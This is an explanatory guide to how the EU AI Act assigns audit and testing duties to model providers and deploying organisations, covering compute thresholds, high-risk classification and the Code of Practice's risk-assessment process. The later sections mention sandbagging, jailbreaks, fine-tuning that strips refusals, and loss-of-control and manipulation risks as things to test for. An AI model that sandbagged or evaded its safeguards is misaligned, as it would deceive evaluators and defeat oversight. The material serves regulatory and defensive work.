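# Auditing generative AI under the EU AI Act: duties of model providers and proof demanded of deploying organisations

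## What the Act regulates and what counts as an audit

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It binds companies and public bodies directly in every member state and, according to the European Commission, also covers firms elsewhere that put AI on the European market. It does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or research done before a release. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages that run to August 2028.

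The Act regulates both AI systems, which are the products people use, and the models inside them. The rules for a system depend on the risk of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices as illegal, including social scoring, and classes sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, with the heaviest duties. Chatbots and some generative tools must make disclosures, and most other systems have no extra duties. General-purpose AI models, the large trained models inside many of these products, have separate rules that depend on what the model can do. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, usually falls under both sets of rules because a product on the market contains a model.

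The Act's list of definitions does not include "audit". The original list, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has 68 terms, and a 2026 amendment added two for sizes of company. Professionals ordinarily use "audit" to mean an examination of a model, system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Several procedures in the Act come close to that, but none is quite what a customer is likely to picture when a company advertises an "AI Act audit".

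### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. An AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one (text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

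A hypothetical chain of three companies illustrates this. A model maker trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software vendor buys access and builds on the model an assistant that answers bank customers' questions and a tool that scores loan applications. A bank licenses both products from the vendor and uses them.

Under the Act, the model maker is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The vendor is the provider of two AI systems. The Act also calls a company that integrates a model into its own system a "downstream provider". The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. A customer who types a question into the assistant has none of these roles, nor does someone who uses a chatbot privately.

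The roles depend on what an organisation does with a particular model or system, so one company can hold several. A model maker that runs its own chatbot is the provider of both the model and the system. If the bank has the vendor build the loan tool to order, then puts it into service under the bank's own name, the bank is also a provider and has a provider's duties, which it can miss if it thinks of itself only as a customer.

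Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the model maker must give companies that build AI systems on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The bank is not one of these providers as long as it only deploys, and for the loan tool it works from the vendor's instructions for use. So when somebody asks the bank to prove that the tool behaves properly, much of what it knows about the underlying model is second-hand.

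The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is used for. Its list of sensitive uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness but not answering general questions about opening hours, although both of the vendor's products may use the same model. A test report on the model alone therefore provides little evidence about the loan tool.

The line between model and system is also harder to apply in a dispute than to define. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the case of Clearview AI, a US company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview answered that its recognition algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of embeddings (numerical codes that represent faces). The company kept operating in most of the US, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences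 in privacy law explain most of that split, as the paper acknowledges, so the case is weak evidence of how the AI Act will work. Still, an auditor who agrees to examine only "the model" will miss a problem in the database.

AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks, raise a similar difficulty. The European Commission considers the general-purpose model that typically underlies an agent separately from the agent itself. The model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether it counts as a systemic-risk model, one capable enough to face additional duties under the Act. The Commission says its views on agents are preliminary.

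### Four kinds of check

The Act does not generally require anyone to commission an outside audit of a generative model. It relies instead on four kinds of check: the provider's own testing, evaluation by outsiders, conformity assessment, and examination by an authority.

For models, the Act relies mainly on the provider's own testing. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, though some open-source models are exempt. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and to conduct and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave. It does not mention an outside evaluator.

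The main basis for external evaluation is the voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Under the Code, a qualified body that had no part in building the model runs its own tests on it, with whatever access the provider grants. Of the four checks, this one is closest to the popular idea of an AI audit, but it has the least support in the Act's own articles.

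Conformity assessment applies to high-risk AI systems, not to generative models on their own. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For seven of the eight areas on the list of sensitive uses, including the one that covers credit scoring, the European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes "internal control", in which the provider assesses its own system. The vendor of the loan tool will therefore certify its own product, and the bank will rely on that certification.

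In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (European technical standards with a special legal effect) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated for this work, must assess the system. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedure in that product's own law, which may require a notified body. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies exist.

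An authority can also examine a model or system itself. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, including the bank's two tools, because the vendor built them on another company's model. The AI Office also supervises some systems, mainly those that a model provider builds on its own model.

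An evaluation by experts appointed by the Commission would satisfy most definitions of an independent audit. But the provider does not commission it and cannot choose who carries it out. The Commission need not order one, so a model can stay on the market for years without such an evaluation.

A different law, the EU's Digital Services Act on online platforms, has an audit requirement that affects some generative AI. It requires independent audits of very large platforms and search engines. If one of these services has an AI system built in, those audits and the service's own risk assessments are the starting point for assessing the AI system too. The Digital Services Act does not require audits of other companies, so their customers cannot assume that one has taken place.

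### The timetable and the Omnibus

As of early December 2026, the duties on models apply but those on high-risk systems do not, so the vendor of the loan tool does not yet have to carry out a conformity assessment. The table gives the amended dates.

| Date | What applies from then | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; Article 50 transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | Unchanged |
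| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses (Annex III), such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which most people call the Omnibus, short for the "Digital Omnibus on AI" in its full name. The law is dated 8 July 2026, which is the safe date to cite because other sources disagree about when it was adopted. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The law firm Cooley gives 29 June, the day of the Council's decision. The law appeared in the Official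 Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

The main reason for the delay was missing standards. The Act sets out in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requested these in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. Member states were also late in setting up their national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. On the original timetable, companies would have had to prove compliance from August 2026 without settled benchmarks and, in many countries, without a working authority to prove it to. The European Union's legislators concluded in the recitals that this would raise costs too much to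 justify keeping the date.

The postponement has a larger effect than the table shows because of a rule for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells or puts into service even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, if the vendor first sells its loan tool in November 2027, it could still sell the unchanged tool to other banks in 2029 without a conformity assessment. It is hard to guess how often this will matter for generative AI, since vendors tend to replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model may well count as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

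### Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice

Following a harmonised standard brings a "presumption of conformity" only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. According to the European Ombudsman, who looks into complaints about EU institutions, the Commission first requests a standard, the standards organisations write it, and the Commission then reviews the result and publishes the reference if satisfied. Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the presumption is available for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question.

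The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities, which must then disprove conformity. A certificate under another standard does not have this effect. The Commission singles out ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, because its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

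The Code of Practice has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. A provider that follows the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. A signatory can also opt out of a chapter, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code warns that it then can't rely on the Code for the matters in that chapter. The provider carries the burden of proof in every case, and the Code gives it an accepted way to meet that burden.

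Only harmonised standards can give a provider a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament's research service says. Article 53 treats reliance on a code and the presumption from a standard in separate sentences, with different wording for each. The EU's legislators later confirmed the distinction in recital 41 of the Omnibus, which states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Some commentary blurs it. The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, says that EU regulators "will assume" that a provider following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements, which is close to a definition of the presumption.

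Under the European Commission's *Article 41* page, common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission itself can adopt, also carry the same presumption as harmonised standards. Makers of generative models still cannot get the presumption from a standard, because by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models.

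## Working out which duties apply

An organisation can work out its duties under the Act from five questions, three about the model and two about the system that contains it:

1. Is the model a general-purpose AI model?
2. Is it also a systemic-risk model?
3. Has someone who modified the model become a provider of it?
4. Is the system's use high-risk?
5. Who is the provider of the high-risk system, and has a deployer taken on that role?

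Model providers and deploying organisations need separate answers, because a high-risk system can use a model far below the systemic-risk threshold, and a systemic-risk model can power a chatbot to which few duties apply.

The bank from the earlier example faces all five questions if it still buys its customer assistant from the vendor but builds the loan-scoring tool in-house. Suppose it licenses a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 2 billion tokens (words and parts of words) from its own loan files. The tool reads an application and gives the applicant a credit score. The bank is then the deployer of the assistant, and both the provider and the deployer of the loan tool.

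### Is it a general-purpose AI model?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model depends on "significant generality", which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer an indicator. A model meets it if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language (including code and speech), or images or video from text.

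The figure comes from a recital of the Act under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight existing models of very roughly that size and got estimates from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the lowest estimate because its makers trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters exceeded the threshold because its makers trained it on 36 trillion.

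The compute indicator can wrongly include or exclude a model, and in those cases classification depends on what the model can actually do. A model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose AI model even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, while a model below 10²³ is one if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. In borderline cases, an auditor should therefore check the model's abilities as well as its compute figure. The bank's licensed model is not borderline, since its training took about 60 times the threshold.

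### Is it a systemic-risk model?

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model presumably has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic-risk model if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For many large language models, a provider or an outsider can estimate the total with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model computes its output, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. If the makers of the bank's licensed model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the result is:

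6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is below the systemic-risk line. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same data, is well over it:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the full parameter count overstates compute. The provider can also estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. An auditor with access to both sets of records can check one result against the other.

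The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30%, if the provider documents its assumptions. Adding 30% to the smaller model's figure gives 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold. Omitting compute is a bigger risk, because for this test the provider must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data. If the provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The 70-billion-parameter model is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations below the threshold, and a heavy second stage of training could use up that margin.

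Compute used for safety testing and failed experiments does not count towards the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In distillation, where developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent does not count either. A small model can therefore gain a good deal of ability from a large one and stay under the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

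A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and the duty to notify can arise before the model exists. In its notification, the provider may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept that safeguards have made a model safe enough to avoid classification. Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, the provider of a model just over the threshold should have a stronger case each year as the leading models improve.

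Both thresholds were current in mid-2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the indicator at the end of July, after the Omnibus took effect. (It also gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, which the Commission published on 18 July 2025.) Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, used 10²⁵ in June. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. A review of the compute threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Anyone with a model near that threshold should therefore check the current figure.

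### Has a modifier become a provider of the model?

By fine-tuning its licensed model, the bank has modified a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's indicator for whether this makes the bank a provider of the modified model is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The same formula gives the bank's share:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 8.4 × 10²⁰

A third of the original 6.3 × 10²⁴ is 2.1 × 10²⁴, which is 2,500 times the compute of the bank's fine-tuning. The number of parameters is the same in both cases, so the difference depends only on the number of tokens. The bank would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens, and it is very unlikely to have that much text about loans.

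If the bank cannot find out or estimate the original compute figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. The bank is still below both thresholds, since its fine-tuning used about a fortieth of the lower one. But for its model, the lower threshold is equivalent to fine-tuning on only about 80 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the ordinary test. A company that plans heavy fine-tuning should therefore get the original compute figure from the model maker, preferably in the contract.

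A modifier that passes the one-third mark has to document only its own modification and the new training data. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified one presumably is too, and the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The European Commission expects this only "in exceptional circumstances". The one-third test comes from non-binding guidelines that the Commission can amend or withdraw, so it needs checking, as do the two thresholds.

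Compute is also a rough guide to how much a modification matters. The Commission is mainly concerned with whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards against answering dangerous requests, and this change may matter more than a long training run on harmless text.

Teichmann, following earlier scholars, calls the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider one of the Act's "most significant grey areas". One example is a company that adapts a general model for medical diagnosis and is unsure whether it must do a conformity assessment. The one-third test doesn't answer this question, because it determines who has duties for the model, whereas conformity assessment depends on what the finished system is for. Similarly, the bank is 2,500 times below the threshold for becoming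 a model provider but still has a provider's duties for the loan tool.

A company can even become the provider of a model without training anything. Some model makers outside the EU exclude the European market. If one does so clearly, and a customer builds its model into a system that the customer puts on the EU market or into service there, the European Commission considers the customer the model's provider. The bank should check its licence for such an exclusion before it does any calculations.

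### Is the use high-risk?

An AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law for that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The bank's loan tool is high-risk by the other route, the Annex III list of sensitive uses.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as the law firm William Fry reads them, the entry on creditworthiness includes credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages, whether the lender uses its own tool or a third party's, but excludes systems that only set prices. A tool's function matters more than its name, so a "pricing" tool is evaluating creditworthiness if it estimates how likely an applicant is to default and the bank uses that estimate to decide whether to lend. The kind of technology does not matter as long as it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The loan tool would still be high-risk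 if the bank replaced its language model with a much simpler machine-learning model.

A system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets through its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently ruling out high-risk uses. The vendor of the customer assistant may therefore make it a high-risk system through marketing alone if it advertises the assistant as able to help with any task in a bank.

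Some systems on the Annex III list are not classed as high-risk because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must still register them. A system that profiles people, using personal data to assess or predict things about them, never qualifies for the exception. Credit scoring is clearly profiling, so the bank cannot use this exception.

The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities are expected to follow.

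### Who is the provider of the high-risk system?

The bank is the provider of its loan tool even though it doesn't sell the tool to anyone. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "putting into service" includes supply "for own use", so the bank becomes the provider when it first uses the tool.

A company that buys a finished system starts out as a deployer, but Article 25 can make it the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. In the first, it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The bank would have taken on the provider's duties if it had bought a loan tool and relabelled it, although a contract can allocate those duties differently. Relabelling the customer assistant does not have this effect, because the assistant is not high-risk.

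In the second situation, the company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. For example, if a bank buys a loan tool whose vendor planned for yearly retraining in its assessment, that retraining is not a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying model with one from another company probably is, because the accuracy and bias results in the vendor's assessment came from the original model.

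The third situation is the easiest to get into by accident. A company takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The bank would do this, without changing the software, if it told its loan officers to paste applications into the customer assistant and ask whether each applicant could afford the loan. A single employee trying this once is a harder case, because it looks more like misuse of the assistant than a decision by the bank to change its purpose.

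When Article 25 applies, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must normally cooperate with the new provider and supply the information the new provider needs. But it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A bank that turned the assistant into a loan adviser against the vendor's terms could have a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's technical file.

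In June 2026 the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Until the guidelines are final, a deployer can best protect itself by recording why it considered each change to a system or its use not to be substantial.

### The open-source exemption

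If the bank's licensed model were free to download, its maker might have fewer duties. Providers of open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so the maker of the 400-billion-parameter model could not use it.

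Many models that people call "open" do not qualify. The maker must publish the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. In the guidelines, the European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. It accepts conditions that require credit to the original developers, and proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

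The maker must not earn money from access to the model either. Charging commercial users counts as earning money even if academics pay nothing, and so does offering the model only on the maker's own website alongside paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access generally does too. An auditor can check most of this from the licence and the download page, without a technical test.

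The exemption does not reduce the bank's duties for its loan tool. Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source AI systems, but not high-risk ones. Using an exempt model can make the bank's work harder, because the bank still has to show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, while the model's maker has no duty to give it the documentation that would help. Before choosing such a model, the bank should find out what the maker has published about training and testing, and whether the bank's own tests can fill the gaps.

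### Common misclassifications

The European Commission considers a model placed on the market, even if it is never sold, when its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Companies that build models for their own use may therefore have model duties they don't expect. If the bank trained its own large language model from scratch and used it only to score applicants, it would be a model provider. An auditor will discover this sooner by checking whom the model's output affects than by looking for a sales contract.

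A loan tool is not merely preparatory just because a loan officer makes the final decision. Mayer Brown explains that under the draft guidelines, referring a person to relevant data can be preparatory, but giving a specific recommendation or evaluation is "decisive". A credit score is an evaluation. The output screen is usually enough to show which of these a tool does. Approval records add to the evidence, because if officers follow the score in nearly every case, the tool is doing much more than preparing their decision.

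In recruitment, a tool that writes a job description from qualifications a manager has chosen can fall outside the high-risk class, but one that generates the required qualifications is high-risk. The two may look identical in a product catalogue, so an auditor has to see what the manager enters and what the tool produces.

Providers also rely too much on their terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. Evidence of this is often in the provider's sales material. For example, if a vendor's terms forbid using its assistant for credit decisions but its demonstration to banks features a loan application, the system is high-risk.

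## What model providers must test and document

The provider of the bank's 70-billion-parameter model must document it. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model, which is over the systemic-risk threshold, must also investigate how its model could cause large-scale harm and justify releasing it. Neither provider has to publish most of its documentation, so an auditor working for the provider can check far more than one working for a customer.

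### Documents for general-purpose AI models

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The *Annex XI* page of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, lists the minimum contents: the model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the training method, the reasons for the main design choices, the data used, and the computing power and energy that training took. The entry on data must explain where the data came from, how the provider selected it, and how the provider checked for unsuitable sources and detectable biases. Article 53 also requires the documentation to cover the testing process and evaluation results.

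An auditor can check some of these entries against each other. For example, the parameter count and number of training tokens of the bank's licensed model imply that training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the provider would need to explain a documented figure half that size. Design choices are harder to audit because a provider can write the reasons for them afterwards, so dated notes from the time of training are better evidence than a later summary.

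Unless the model is exempt, the provider must also inform companies that build AI systems on it. The bank is one of these because it builds its own loan tool. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what the bank should receive, including the acceptable use policy, the largest input the model accepts, and the type and origin of the training data. The list omits training compute, energy use, bias checks and test results. But the bank can ask how well the model reads financial documents, because Article 53 entitles it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations.

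The model provider can withhold trade secrets. A provider that follows the Code of Practice has 14 days to supply the documentation unless it has a legitimate reason for delay, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The bank's auditor can check what the bank asked for, what it received, and whether the loan tool complies with the acceptable use policy.

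Article 53 also requires a copyright policy. European law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. The policy must explain how the provider respects these reservations. Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter agree to obey robots.txt (a file that lists what automated crawlers may copy from a website), not to bypass paywalls, and to avoid sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. With the crawler's logs, an auditor can sample sites that had reserved their rights and check whether the crawler copied them. An outsider without the logs can ask the model for passages from protected books, or send a complaint to the provider's contact point and see how the provider responds.

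The last of the four duties is to publish a summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. An auditor who also has the technical documentation can check that the two agree. Some providers have been reluctant to discuss their data. In December 2025, the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores model makers on openness, gave the French company Mistral zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Mistral's help page stated that the company does not discuss its training datasets. The score measures voluntary openness rather than compliance with Article 53. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

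### The four extra duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55(1) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The technical documentation for these models must also describe the evaluation criteria, the metrics and the method for finding limitations. An auditor can compare that description with the reported scores to see whether the provider changed its metric after seeing the results.

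The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from developing, selling or using the model. The assessment must therefore start before release.

The third duty requires the provider to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and an auditor can date that moment from internal messages and incident logs.

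Finally, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Code requires it to name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include criminal or other non-state groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This is specific enough that an auditor could test the defences by hiring a team of roughly that strength to try to break in.

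The second duty, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, is the hardest to audit from the Act alone. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it unclear what this means in practice. The Code's safety and security chapter sets out a method.

### From a list of risks to a release decision

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a process that a provider completes before putting a systemic-risk model on the market. The process starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a document that covers all the provider's models and explains how the provider will assess risks and which risks it will accept. The provider must reassess this framework at least every 12 months and record what it changed and why. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has released a template that any provider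 can copy.

For each model, the provider compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It decides which of them are systemic by considering what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how people will get access to it. Four risks always go on the list:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more damaging.
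- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

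The provider then writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. One scenario for manipulation might be a campaign that uses the model to hold long, personalised conversations with millions of voters. The scenario determines what the provider should test. An experiment that measures people's opinions before and after a long conversation with the model would provide far more evidence about that campaign than multiple-choice questions about persuasion.

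The provider then gathers evidence. Some comes from sources that do not depend on the model, such as scientific literature, incident databases and expert interviews. The rest comes from model evaluations, which can include red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The provider must also test without a fixed script to find unexpected abilities.

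From this the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Under the Code, the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, used words in its 2026 system card (a public account of a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. An estimate like this is difficult to audit directly, but an auditor can ask what the company would do differently at "low" than at "very low", and whether it did so.

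The provider compares its results with risk tiers it defined beforehand. For the four risks above, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, weaknesses in the tests and safeguards that fail.

Suppose a tier starts at 60% success on a set of hacking tasks and a new model scores 52%. If outsiders used better prompts and tools to raise the scores of the provider's earlier models by 10 percentage points after release, a margin of at least 10 points makes sense. Adding 10 points brings the new model to 62%, which puts it in the tier.

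The Code lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET considers it critical that the provider does so in advance, so that it cannot adjust its tolerance to suit a release. The provider can still revise its framework later, so an auditor should compare the dates in the framework's change record with the dates of the tests. If the provider raised the threshold for a risk tier shortly after a model crossed it, the provider needs a strong justification for the change.

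The provider may go ahead only if it judges each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users. They must suit the form of release, because a filter on the provider's servers does not cover downloaded copies of the model.

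A provider can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and create no materially different risk scenario. This mostly helps with smaller versions of an existing model.

### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3.1 of the Code sets three standards for model evaluations. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test the provider actually ran. Leaked test questions in the training data would undermine it, and so would too few attempts. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

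highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails at a task 10 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, that upper limit falls to 3%. Even 3% may be too much if an attacker can keep trying, because 20 independent attempts at that rate have a 46% chance of at least one success. An auditor should therefore check the number of attempts before giving much weight to a claim that the model "could not" do something.

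External validity means that a result holds outside the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network with no defenders may fail against a real company, and one that fails with basic tools may succeed with better ones. The provider can show external validity by documenting how its test environment differs from real conditions.

A test is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. This is easier to achieve with automated tests than with tests that depend on expert judgement. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the highly specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The finding depended mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated guidance when people tested it. The finding may well be right, but another team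 would need comparable experts to repeat the work, and those experts might apply a different standard.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities in a test. The provider must at least match the elicitation skills of the people misusing the model in its scenarios. If a scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, testers must give the model the tools, computing time and further training that such a group could arrange. Tests must also match how ordinary customers will use the model, so a model that customers will run as an agent with a web browser needs tests with a browser.

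The provider also has to reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming when it detects a test).

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reported methods with Appendix 3.2. Those methods included flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and counting a success in any of five attempts in biological or similar tests. The models date from 2025, so the comparison is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to current practice. A provider that reports extra attempts may still have tested the model without tools or fine-tuning.

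Appendix 3.3 requires tests of whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely they are to weaken in future. Testers must attack the safeguards, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) or fine-tuning that removes the refusals. The depth of testing depends on how much the release decision relies on each safeguard. If a model is harmless even without its filter, a brief test of the filter is enough.

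### The Model Report and the model specification

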